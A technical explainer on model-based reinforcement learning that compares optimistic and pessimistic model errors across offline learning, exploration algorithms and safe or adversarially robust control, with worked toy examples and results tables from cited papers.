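The long runs reduce the effect of optimistic value estimates. After $H$ simulated steps, the agent adds its estimate of the remaining value, discounted by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an overestimate of 20 still adds 19 after five steps, but only 1.5 after 256. Stricter uncertainty thresholds shortened the runs and worsened the agent's performance. When runs stopped at the 90th percentile of the dataset's uncertainty, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent severely overestimated its returns. Longer runs also give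 the planner more model errors to exploit, as the previous section described. NEUBAY still benefits from longer runs because its value estimates are more biased than its simulated rewards.

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on 33 datasets:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
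| D4RL Adroit (a robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based only) |
| D4RL AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based only) |

NEUBAY had the highest mean on seven datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It trailed in all four averages, although each comparison was with the best of many competitors, and it was far behind on AntMaze.

Ni and colleagues grouped the datasets by the quality of the behaviour and how widely it ranged. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Conservative methods still have their clearest advantage on the last group. The Bayesian approach did better on the middle group than on the low-quality data, where the slot-machine example suggests it should do best.

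Adding a penalty to NEUBAY and leaving everything else unchanged gives a fairer test of pessimism itself. The last column shows a version without a penalty that sees only the current state and so cannot adapt during an episode:

| Benchmark | No penalty | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | No penalty, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
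| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Strong penalties hurt performance on average, most of all on low-quality data. On some datasets, however, a well-chosen penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper with medium-quality data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper with random data. These two improvements needed different values of $\lambda$.

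The results in the last column weaken the explanation from the slot machines. On NeoRL the agent without memory did slightly better, and on D4RL locomotion it lost only about four points. Adapting during the episode helped a lot in the mazes but added little to the locomotion scores, so much of NEUBAY's performance there must come from the large ensemble, the long runs and the careful training.

Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. They say this is common practice, including among the methods they compare against. A user with only a fixed dataset would have to choose the penalty or threshold without seeing how well the resulting policies perform.

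## Exploration when pessimistic errors go uncorrected

An agent that collects its own data corrects its model only for the actions it takes. In the three-action example, the true returns of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 5, 8 and 2. Suppose the agent now chooses again and again and refits its model after each choice, and that an action's estimate changes only when the agent tries that action. On average, the two models develop like this:

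| | First estimates for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Actions the agent tries | Final estimates | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6, 3, 4 | $a$ | 5, 3, 4 | $a$ |
| Model 2 | 6, 3, 9 | $c$, then $a$ | 5, 3, 2 | $a$ |

With Model 2, the agent tries $c$, learns that its value is 2 and returns to $a$. With Model 1, it keeps choosing $a$ and corrects its estimate of $a$'s value from 6 to 5, which is still higher than its estimates for $b$ and $c$. It never tries $b$ under either model. The optimistic error on $c$ was corrected because it led the agent to try $c$, but the pessimistic error on $b$ persists because it keeps the agent from collecting data on $b$.

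The two errors also reduce reward by different amounts. Suppose the agent gives its first estimate for $c$ the same weight as one observation, and every outcome equals its average. The agent then gives up on $c$ after two tries, which earn it 6 less in total than choosing $a$ would have. The error on $b$ reduces its reward by 3 at every decision, or by 300 over a hundred decisions.

*Optimistic Simulated Exploration as an Incentive for Real Exploration* (Danihelka, 2009) describes an asymmetry between optimistic and pessimistic models and credits the idea to Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook. An agent that acts on an optimistic model either finds a better path or makes the model more accurate. If the model is pessimistic, the agent assumes that no better path exists and so misses one that does.

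Bad luck can create the same trap. Suppose the model rates $b$ at 9, and this estimate again counts as one observation. If the first try of $b$ fails, which happens one time in five, the estimate drops to 4.5, below the 5 of $a$, and the agent never tries $b$ again. The estimate of $b$ therefore has to stay optimistic even after a few bad outcomes.

### A model that confirms itself

Control theorists studied this trap decades ago as the closed-loop identification problem, and Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, connect it to current agents. An agent that repeatedly fits the most likely model and follows the best policy in it can settle on a model $\hat M$ and a policy $\hat\pi$ that agree with each other. The model is then correct for every action that $\hat\pi$ takes, but may be wrong about all the others. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the real environment,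 it follows that

$$J_{\hat M}(\pi^*)\;\le\;J_{\hat M}(\hat\pi)\;=\;J_M(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J_M(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model, the second because the model is right along the path of $\hat\pi$, and the third because $\pi^*$ is the best policy in reality. If the agent has settled on a policy worse than $\pi^*$, the last inequality is strict, so the model must be pessimistic about $\pi^*$. In the three-action example, the four values are 3, 5, 5 and 8. The agent predicts the results of its own behaviour perfectly, so comparing predicted with real returns doesn't reveal the problem.

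Petr Mandl proved in 1974 that the agent finds the true model if every pair of candidate models differs at every state and action, because every observation then helps to tell them apart. This condition rarely holds. Models 1 and 2 agree about $a$, so the agent cannot distinguish them no matter how many times it tries $a$.

### Why pessimism outside the data discourages exploration

If a model is optimistic on its training data and pessimistic elsewhere, the agent overvalues familiar actions and undervalues unfamiliar ones, and both errors discourage exploration. The agent keeps choosing familiar actions, so refitting the model on new data soon removes the optimism about them, but the pessimism about unfamiliar actions remains.

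In online learning, the data policy is the mixture of the agent's earlier policies, so this pattern of errors protects the agent only from doing worse than before.

In their survey, Wei and colleagues expect agents trained with RAMBO's objective to explore more conservatively and exploit model errors less. They expect agents based on control as inference, such as VMBPO, to explore more, because their models are optimistic on the data. As an example, they cite Eysenbach and colleagues, who found that the goal appeared closer in the model than it really was, which can help when rewards are rare.

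These are predictions rather than measured results. The second also depends on how the agent uses the model, since the reward correction in Eysenbach and colleagues' full method discouraged exploration even though the model was optimistic.

### Noise, generalisation and outside data

The simplest way to correct a pessimistic error is to act randomly now and then. If the agent picks one of the three actions at random on every tenth decision, it tries $b$ about once in 30 decisions. If the first estimate again counts as one observation, an average outcome raises the estimate for $b$ from 3 to 5.5, and the agent switches to $b$.

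Noise works much less well if the reward requires a sequence of unusual actions. If each of five necessary actions comes up once in 30 decisions, the whole sequence comes up about once in 24 million attempts. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) cites a proof that random action noise can take exponentially many episodes to find the best policy. Noise also lowers the total reward if every movement is penalized.

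Generalisation can also help, because a neural network's prediction for $b$ may change when the agent collects data on $a$, though not necessarily in the right direction.

A third way to correct the error is to use data from another source, such as the exploration distribution in LAMPS. If those data include $b$, the next fit corrects the estimate for $b$ whatever the agent prefers. The guarantee for LAMPS is vacuous if $b$ never occurs in them.

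### Assuming the best about the unknown

Optimistic algorithms don't rely on luck or outside data. They deliberately overrate whatever the agent doesn't know. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the loss against the best policy to explain why this works. If $\tilde J$ is the optimistic prediction and $\hat\pi$ the policy the agent chooses, then

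$$J_M(\pi^*)-J_M(\hat\pi)=\big[J_M(\pi^*)-\tilde J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\tilde J(\hat\pi)-J_M(\hat\pi)\big].$$

If $\tilde J$ never underestimates a policy, the first bracket is at most zero, because $\tilde J(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\pi^*)\ge J_M(\pi^*)$. The loss is then at most the second bracket, which is the overestimate of the chosen policy. In the offline bound, the loss is instead at most the underestimate of the comparison policy. An offline agent therefore needs data on a good policy, while an online agent needs data on the policy it has just chosen, which it can collect by running that policy.

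Once the agent with Model 1 has corrected its estimate of $a$, the first bracket is $8-5=3$ and the second is 0, so the whole loss of 3 comes from too little optimism. When the agent with Model 2 tries $c$, the brackets are $8-9=-1$ and $9-2=7$, so the loss of 6 comes from an overestimate that experience will remove.

R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2003, applies this principle to problems with finitely many states and actions:

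1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it $m$ times.
2. Build a model that uses observed frequencies for known pairs and assumes that every unknown pair leads to the highest possible reward forever.
3. Follow the best policy in this model, and update the model whenever a pair becomes known.

R-MAX's construction is the reverse of MOReL's, in which unknown state-action pairs lead to a state with a large negative reward. In the three-action example with $m=20$ and enough data on $a$, R-MAX rates $b$ and $c$ at 10 and tries each 20 times. Over these 40 decisions, the agent earns an average of 5, the same as it would have earned from $a$. Afterwards it almost certainly chooses $b$ and earns 3 more per decision than it would from $a$.

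UCRL, a later algorithm for small problems, is optimistic about the transitions instead. It considers every model statistically compatible with the data and picks the policy and model that together give the highest return. Its total loss grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, while the guaranteed bound on R-MAX's loss grows as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, these are 100 and 464 after 10,000 episodes.

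Both algorithms become impractical with many states because they have too many actions to try. Danihelka measured this in a deterministic grid world with 3,277 states and four actions in each. The agent started with a 217-step path to the goal and had to find the shortest path, which has 203 steps. A standard agent that gave every untried action the highest value tried 12,797 of the roughly 13,100 state-action pairs.

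Danihelka's own model was less optimistic. It assumed that an action has the same effect in a new state as it had the last time it moved the agent, and it ignored walls. If the agent ran into a wall, the recorded transition replaced the wrong prediction. The agent looked for promising paths in this model first and then tried them in the real grid:

| Method | Real steps until the final policy | State-action pairs tried |
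|---|---|---|
| Highest value for every untried action | 19,673 | 12,797 |
| Random simulated paths of up to 3 steps | 2,830 | 902 |
| Random simulated paths of up to 6 steps | 4,967 | 1,864 |
| Random simulated paths of up to 12 steps | 5,291 | 3,668 |
| Systematic search from states whose value changed | 6,372 | 3,536 |

All five found the shortest path, although short simulated paths do not guarantee this. The model suited the task unusually well because it could only make errors about walls, and those errors were always optimistic. Danihelka left open how to learn such models for other environments.

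### Letting the planner choose the outcome

UCRL's search over all plausible models is too expensive for robots and other systems with continuous states. Curi and colleagues turned it into an ordinary planning problem. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, uses a model that predicts a mean next state $\mu(s,a)$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\Sigma(s,a)$. The planner may assume any next state of the form

$$\tilde s'=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\Sigma(s,a)\,\eta,\qquad \eta\in[-1,1]^p,$$

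where $p$ is the number of state dimensions and $\beta$ sets the width of the range. The planner chooses $\eta$ together with the action, as if the agent could control its own luck, so any planner that can handle $p$ extra inputs will do. In the real environment, the agent carries out only the action.

Suppose the model predicts that one push moves the robot 10 cm across a carpet, give or take 4 cm. H-UCRL plans as if the push moved it 14 cm. If a good plan depends on this assumption, the robot drives onto the carpet and collects data on how far each push moves it. The data narrow the range and remove most of the optimism.

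The guarantee requires that, with high probability, the true next state, apart from noise, lies within the range for every state and action. Neural networks don't ensure this without recalibration. Curi and colleagues prove that the average loss per episode goes to zero for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with well-understood uncertainty. But their bound contains $\beta$ raised to the number of steps in an episode, a factor of about a million for $\beta=2$ and 20 steps.

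The H-UCRL experiments used ensembles of five networks and compared H-UCRL with two other strategies. A greedy agent maximised the average return over the plausible models. An agent using Thompson sampling drew one plausible model per episode and planned as if it were true.

The clearest test was a pendulum that the agent had to swing upright. It earned a reward only near the top and paid a penalty for using its motor. Doing nothing cost nothing, while a small swing cost something and earned nothing. The size of the penalty determined which agents learned the task:

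- Without a penalty, all three strategies solved it, because random movements were enough to find the swing.
- With a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy agent found the solution only in some runs.
- With a weight of 0.2, only H-UCRL solved it.

When the penalty was larger, the greedy agent predicted that a full swing would not earn enough reward to outweigh it. The agent therefore left the pendulum hanging and never collected the data that would have changed that prediction.

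Optimism made no difference on two robot-arm tasks, reaching for a goal and pushing an object to one. In both, the reward changed smoothly with distance, so the agent could learn where to go from small movements. When Curi and colleagues rewarded the reaching arm only near the goal, H-UCRL did better than the other methods, especially with larger penalties. On half-cheetah, H-UCRL learned faster at every penalty level, including zero.

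Thompson sampling, another standard exploration method, did poorly. Curi and colleagues suggest that a network may be optimistic in one region and pessimistic in another, so an agent that relies on a single network for a whole episode gives up a good plan at the first region where the network is pessimistic. H-UCRL can instead assume a good outcome at every step.

### Training the model to be optimistic

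H-UCRL leaves the training of the model alone and adds optimism during planning. Mete and colleagues add it to the training objective and need no uncertainty estimate. They build on reward-biased maximum likelihood, which P. R. Kumar and Allan Becker proposed in 1982 as a solution to the closed-loop problem. After $t$ observations, the agent picks the model that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\,\max_\pi J_{\hat M}(\pi)+\frac1t\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D}\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a).$$

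This resembles RAMBO's objective with the sign of the return reversed. The reward term favors the model with the higher predicted return when models fit the data equally well. If the agent has only chosen $a$, raising the estimate for $b$ to 10 does not lower the likelihood of the data, so the agent tries $b$.

The weight $\alpha(t)$ has to go to zero so that the model becomes accurate wherever the agent keeps collecting data. But it has to do so slowly enough that $t\,\alpha(t)$ still grows without limit, which keeps the reward term strong enough to overcome pessimism about actions the agent has stopped trying. For example, suppose $t\,\alpha(t)$ is 2 and $b$ has succeeded in 80% of its tries. The objective then gives an estimated success probability for $b$ of 0.89 after 20 tries and 0.82 after 200.

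To apply this to neural networks, Mete and colleagues add the following loss to a world model's usual training objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{opt}}=-\alpha\sum_\ell A_\ell\,\log\hat M(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)-\eta\sum_\ell H\big(\hat M(\cdot\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\big).$$

The sums run over simulated transitions. $A_\ell$ is the advantage, which is positive if the simulated run went better than the value network predicted. The loss makes transitions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, just as policy-gradient methods do for actions. The second term rewards randomness, measured by the entropy $H$, which stops the model from putting all its probability on a single lucky outcome.

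The practical version differs from the 1982 method in two ways. First, it keeps $\alpha$ fixed at 0.0001, so the conditions for convergence don't hold. Mete and colleagues say a constant weight may be too simple and leave the analysis of their gradient method to future work. Second, it adjusts the model to raise the return of the current policy instead of the return of the best policy in the model. In the three-action example, if the policy always chose $a$ in simulation, the method would raise the model's estimate for $a$ and leave its estimate for $b$ at 3. The method therefore needs a policy that occasionally tries $b$ in simulation and a model that gives $b$ some chance of success.

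Mete and colleagues tested the loss in DreamerV3 and in STORM, a world model based on the transformer architecture. On Atari 100K, a set of 26 video games with about two hours of play each, the average human-normalised score (0% for random play, 100% for a human) rose from 97% to 153% with DreamerV3 and from 76% to 81% with STORM. The averages and medians for some of the DreamerV3 tasks are less uniform:

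| Task | Average, without → with the loss | Median, without → with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 → 16,816 | 8,955 → 7,215 |
| Up N Down | 24,954 → 91,717 | 14,185 → 51,325 |
| Private Eye | 894 → 1,676 | 100 → 100 |
| Acrobot Swingup Sparse, from state variables | 8.4 → 34.6 | 1.5 → 28.0 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse, from state variables | 664 → 747 | 762 → 784 |

Krull and Up N Down account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points gained on Atari. Krull's median fell, so a few very good results must have raised its average. The optimistic version had a higher average in 14 of the 26 games, a lower one in 11, and tied in one.

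The evidence is better for the control tasks with rare rewards, Acrobot and Cartpole, where both the average and the median rose, although the Acrobot score was still very low on a scale that goes up to 1,000. On most other control tasks, the two versions performed about the same. In the game Freeway, where neither version of DreamerV3 scored, the loss raised STORM's average from 0 to 6.4, but the median stayed at 0.

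The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from optimism. The entropy term contributed too, since the agent did worse when Mete and colleagues removed it. The loss adds little computation. With it, training on one Atari game took 138 minutes instead of 115 for DreamerV3 and 178 instead of 170 for STORM.

### Too much optimism

An agent that is too optimistic keeps trying actions that look good only under an inaccurate model. Pacchiano and colleagues observed this problem in an ensemble version of their algorithm. At each simulated step, every network predicted a reward and a next state, and the agent used the most favourable predictions. The least accurate networks made the predictions furthest from the ensemble's average, and the agent used those networks most often. The optimizer's curse applies here too, with the agent choosing among models instead of plans.

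They therefore excluded any network whose predicted return differed from the ensemble's average by more than a set radius. The table gives the average number of real steps needed to solve a simple pendulum-balancing task, with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Allowed radius | 3 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,850 ± 166 | 2,350 ± 300 | 3,300 ± 953 |
| 5 | 2,000 ± 274 | 2,575 ± 251 | 3,225 ± 675 |
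| No limit | 2,000 ± 353 | 2,775 ± 467 | 5,850 ± 2,037 |

More networks made learning slower in every row of the table, because the most favourable of ten predictions is more extreme than the most favourable of three. When an agent picks a network at random, as MBPO does, a larger ensemble usually helps. Pacchiano and colleagues claim only that the optimistic agent, with three networks and a small radius, compared well with MBPO, which used seven, on pendulum, hopper and half-cheetah.

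Excessive optimism can be a problem in small environments too. On RiverSwim, a six-state test where the agent must swim against a current, UCRL2 (a version of UCRL) overestimated the value of its policy for a long time and learned slowly. Pacchiano and colleagues did better with milder optimism, adding random noise to the estimates and using the highest of ten draws. They prove that each draw of the reward is high enough with probability at least 10%, so at least one of ten independent draws is high enough with probability at least $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$. Their corollary instead gives $1-0.1^{10}$, which doesn't follow from the 10% figure.

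Mete and colleagues likewise found that their agent did poorly on the sparse Cartpole task when they raised $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. At that strength, the reward term can outweigh the data. The argument for optimism assumes that the model learns from disappointing attempts. If the reward term keeps restoring the optimistic prediction, or if the network is too small to represent the obstacle, the agent may repeat its mistake indefinitely.

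### Cautious in simulation, optimistic in the environment

Pessimism protects a policy from the model's errors, and optimism leads the agent to data that correct them. An agent can use both if it treats simulated and real experience differently. *COPlanner*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), does this by reversing the sign of one term. At each step, the planner draws a few candidate actions from the policy, simulates several steps after each and picks the one with the highest

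$$\sum_t r_t+\kappa\sum_t u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the disagreement within an ensemble. Combined with MBPO, COPlanner uses $\kappa=-2$ in simulation and $\kappa=+1$ in the real environment, with five candidates and five simulated steps. The policy itself trains only on ordinary rewards, so it doesn't learn to seek uncertainty for its own sake.

In the three-action example, suppose $u$ is 0 for $a$ and 4 for untried actions, and $\kappa$ is −1 in simulation and +1 in the environment. Model 1 rates $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 6, 3 and 4. In simulation their scores are 6, −1 and 0, so the policy trains on $a$. In the environment their scores are 6, 7 and 8, so the agent tries $c$ and then $b$. Once it has data on $b$, the penalty disappears and the policy can switch to $b$. The policy proposes the candidate actions, however, so this works only if it still proposes $b$ occasionally.

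Wang and colleagues combined COPlanner with MBPO and with DreamerV3 and ran each task with eight random seeds:

| Combined with | Tasks | Gain in performance | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 8 DeepMind Control tasks, from state variables | 16.9% | 40% better |
| MBPO | 4 MuJoCo tasks | 32.8% | Nearly doubled |
| DreamerV3 | 8 DeepMind Control tasks, from images | 9.6% | More than doubled |

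On one walking task, for example, MBPO needed 100,000 real steps to reach a score of 700, and COPlanner needed about 60,000.

They also tested each half of the method alone on four tasks. Optimistic exploration clearly improved both learning speed and final performance on all of them. Cautious simulation helped less, and the combination worked best. Cautious simulation alone slowed early learning on an image-based hopping task, and one run on the sparse Cartpole task failed to learn at all. These results support the argument that an online agent's performance suffers more when pessimistic errors go uncorrected than when it trains on some optimistic ones, but they cover only four simulated tasks and one form of cautious simulation.

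### Exploring near the edge of familiar behaviour

A bonus for uncertainty can send the agent to places irrelevant to its task. RECON, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Conservatism*, rewards uncertainty only if the agent can find its way back. The method is for imitation learning, in which the agent has expert demonstrations but no reward function. A discriminator network scores how much the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's, and this score $D$ replaces the reward.

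RECON trains two policies in the same world model. The main policy, which the agent uses after training, earns $D-10\,U$ at each simulated step, where $U$ is the ensemble's disagreement. The explorer, which only collects data, earns

$$D+10\,U\,G.$$

$G$ measures recoverability on a scale from 0 to 1. To compute it, the agent runs the main policy for five simulated steps from the last state of the explorer's simulated run, then checks whether the behaviour in the last three steps scores about as high as the main policy usually does. If it doesn't, $G$ is close to 0 and the explorer gets almost no reward for the uncertainty.

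In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer takes over for 15 periods of ten steps each, and the main policy controls the other 350 steps. The data thus include small departures from the expert's path and the main policy's attempts to recover from them.

The natural comparison is CMIL, an earlier method with the same kind of cautious main policy but no explorer. The table gives the main policy's results after training, averaged over three seeds, in normal conditions and with a delay that did not occur in training:

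| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL with delay | RECON with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand (return) | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker Run (return) | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Drawer Open (success) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Faucet Close (success) | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Handle Press (success) | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammer (success) | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% |
| U-Maze (success) | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
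| PointMaze (success) | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The gains are large on three or four tasks and small or absent on the rest. Chen and colleagues name Hammer among the tasks with especially large gains, but the 2.5% success rate on Hammer in normal conditions doesn't support this. With only three seeds, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

In PointMaze, CMIL had little data on how to recover near one of the turns, and its policy often ran into the wall there. RECON spent more of its exploration close to the expert's path, and its model's 15-step prediction error on expert data was 38% lower than CMIL's. Across all eight tasks, RECON's error was 7% to 38% lower on six and nearly the same on two.

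Chen and colleagues tested uncertainty alone by removing $G$ and halving the bonus to keep its size comparable. The agent learned about as well at first but did worse later, most clearly on Walker Run and PointMaze.

Recoverability is itself a prediction of the learned model. If the model wrongly predicts that the main policy can't recover from some region, $G$ is low there, so the explorer has no reason to visit and the prediction goes uncorrected. RECON therefore reduces self-confirming errors near the expert's behaviour but can leave pessimistic errors farther out. These remaining errors matter less in imitation learning, where the expert's behaviour is the target, than in a task where the best policy is far from anything the agent has seen.

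## Safety constraints and the two signs of error

A model can also be wrong about harm that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose that whenever the robot slides off the polished strip, it breaks a glass vase by the left wall of the room. The reward depends only on reaching the dock, so breaking the vase doesn't reduce it.

One can describe such harm with a constraint cost $C(s,a)$, here 1 for breaking the vase and 0 otherwise, and require a policy's expected total cost $K_M(\pi)$ to stay below a limit $b$. If $W(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ onwards, the signed cost error is

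$$\delta^C_W(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[W(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[W(s')\big].$$

The signed cost error is the signed model error with cost in place of reward, so its signs have the opposite meaning. A negative cost error is optimistic, because the model predicts less harm than occurs. The signed simulation lemma also holds for costs.

A model can be optimistic about safety cost and pessimistic about reward. The model trained without slides predicts that the strip is harmless, but the real chance of breaking the vase is 0.2, so its cost error is −0.2 wherever the dock is. Its reward error is +0.09 with the dock on the right and −0.09 with the dock on the left, so in the second room it underestimates both the reward and the hazard. A model that predicts slides correctly but wrongly predicts a short cut from the far side to the dock overestimates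 the reward and has no error in its cost estimate.

### Why a reward penalty does not limit harm

The penalties of offline learning lower the predicted reward of unfamiliar actions, and unfamiliar actions aren't always the harmful ones. Suppose the robot has crossed the strip thousands of times and has never taken the detour, but its model happens to be right about both:

| Route | Real return | Return after a penalty of 0.05 on the detour | Chance of breaking the vase |
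|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | 0.65 | 0.65 | 20% |
| Detour | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0% |

The penalty makes the robot switch from the detour, where it never breaks the vase, to the strip, where it breaks the vase one time in five. The penalised predictions are valid lower bounds on the real returns, and the robot loses only 0.01 of return. The guarantee for the reward therefore holds, but it doesn't cover damage to the vase.

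Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each broken vase would make the robot take the detour again. But if the other rewards and the penalty were ten times as large, the same deduction would be too small. The deduction also does nothing if the model misses the hazard, because it then predicts no broken vases.

To limit harm, the agent needs an estimate $\tilde K(\pi)$ that is never below the actual harm. If it considers only policies with $\tilde K(\pi)\le b$, the policy it chooses will actually meet the limit $b$. On the strip, if the model is known to misplace up to 0.2 of the probability, the agent has to allow for a 20% chance of breaking the vase, even if the model predicts none. With a limit of 5%, it rejects the strip. Overestimating harm can reduce the agent's return or leave it with no policy whose estimated harm is within the limit.

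### Safe under every plausible model

An agent that learns online also has to avoid harm while it collects data. H-UCRL and similar methods would send the agent wherever some plausible model predicts a high return. Safe exploration methods usually restrict the agent to policies that are safe under every plausible model, then use an optimistic model to choose which of those policies to try.

Suppose the dock is 20 cm ahead of the robot on a carpet, a vase is 25 cm ahead, and each push moves the robot between 6 and 14 cm. Two pushes might reach the dock, but they might also carry the robot 28 cm, into the vase. One push is safe under every plausible model. If that push moves the robot 11 cm and the result narrows the range to between 10 and 12 cm, a second push will take the robot at most 23 cm from the start, so it is safe too.

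*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for systems that run continuously, without resets. The agent models the dynamics with Gaussian processes. After $n$ updates, the plausible set $\mathcal F_n$ contains every function that stays within the model's error bars at all states and actions. A policy is pessimistically safe if it satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set for every function in $\mathcal F_n$ and every possible disturbance.

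Among these policies, the agent looks for one that reaches a state with high uncertainty under at least one function in $\mathcal F_n$. It may never reach that state, because the function is probably wrong. If the real path stays close to the planned one, the agent collects the intended data. Otherwise, it must have passed through a state where its model was inaccurate and collected data there. Exploration ends when no safe policy leads to an uncertain state under any plausible function.

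The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The real dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on their complexity, so that they stay inside $\mathcal F_n$ at every update with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- Random disturbances never exceed a known size.
- The agent starts in a safe set where a known controller can keep it indefinitely, and it can steer between any two states of that set in limited time.
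- Data reduce the uncertainty fast enough, which holds for the usual Gaussian process models on a bounded region.

Under these assumptions, the agent respects the constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then the agent has certified essentially every policy that is actually safe by a margin $\epsilon$, provided a continuous chain of safe policies connects it to those the agent could certify at the start. The agent cannot certify a safe policy without such a chain, because it would have to risk harm to learn about that policy. No algorithm that must stay safe throughout could correct this pessimistic error.

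The smallest achievable $\epsilon$ depends on the disturbances and on how the system amplifies errors. If each step adds an error of 1 mm and magnifies existing errors by 20%, the planned and real paths can be 187 mm apart after 20 steps. If each step instead shrinks existing errors by 10%, the paths stay within 9 mm of each other over the same 20 steps.

An agent with a particular task doesn't need to explore everything. In each round, a second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore computes the best return that any plausible model allows and the best return that the agent can guarantee with a safe policy. The guaranteed return includes a deduction for uncertainty, much like MOPO's penalty. When the two returns are close, the agent stops exploring, even if it knows little about the rest of the system. Its final policy is then nearly as good as the best policy in the connected safe set. This result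 also requires an accurate model inside the safe set, and it covers rewards only over a fixed planning horizon.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone following a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances, and on a simulated racing car. They measured how far each vehicle strayed from the path of an agent that knew the dynamics. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much deviation as either of two alternatives. One never updated its model, and the other explored for the first 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before starting the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use. To make this possible, the implementation checks safety on a finite sample of plausible models. Prajapat and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that this preserves the guarantee.

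### Optimism against an adversary

Uncertainty about the dynamics is one reason to consider a worst case. Another is that conditions can change after training, as when a car has to brake on ice. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended H-UCRL to this problem. In their algorithm, RH-UCRL, an adversary with policy $\bar\pi$ also acts on the environment, and the agent wants the highest return against the worst adversary:

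$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}J_M(\pi,\bar\pi).$$

In each episode, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case return, assuming the most favourable dynamics within the model's error bars. The adversary then chooses its response to that policy, assuming the least favourable dynamics. Both act in the real environment, so the data cover promising behaviour and dangerous disturbances. After training, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate of its return.

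If the error bars are reliable and shrink fast enough, the average shortfall against the best robust policy goes to zero. The bound on this shortfall, like H-UCRL's, grows exponentially with episode length.

Curi and colleagues tested policies on simulated robots by freezing each trained policy and training a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. RH-UCRL generally had the best worst-case returns, and on a pendulum task it was the only method whose policy still balanced the pendulum against the new adversary. A version of RH-UCRL whose adversary used average instead of pessimistic predictions learned to balance the pendulum in training but failed this test. Plain H-UCRL often had good average returns but poor worst-case returns.

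This robustness applies only to the reward. In the room with the vase, an adversary that minimises the return would try to keep the robot from the dock but would have no reason to push it towards the vase.

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add a constraint. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, requires a safety score $J_u$ to stay at or above $b$ against every adversary. The disturbance that hurts the return most may differ from the one that hurts safety most, and this defeats the standard method of adding a weighted safety score to the return. Suppose a policy faces one of two gusts of wind and needs a safety score of 5:

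| | Return | Safety score | Return + 2 × (safety score − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Crosswind | 9 | 6 | 11 |

An adversary that minimises the combined score picks the crosswind, although the headwind gives the lower return and both gusts are safe. RHC-UCRL instead subtracts a penalty only when the safety score is too low:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;b-J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\big)\Big].$$

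If a policy is safe against every adversary, the penalty is always zero and the adversary minimises the return as intended. In the example, the adversary picks the headwind and the objective is 5.

However, the weight $\lambda$ has to be large. If the crosswind lowered the safety score to 4.9, a weight of 30 would reduce the objective there from 9 to 6, and the adversary would still choose the headwind. The violation would affect the agent's choice only if the weight were above 40.

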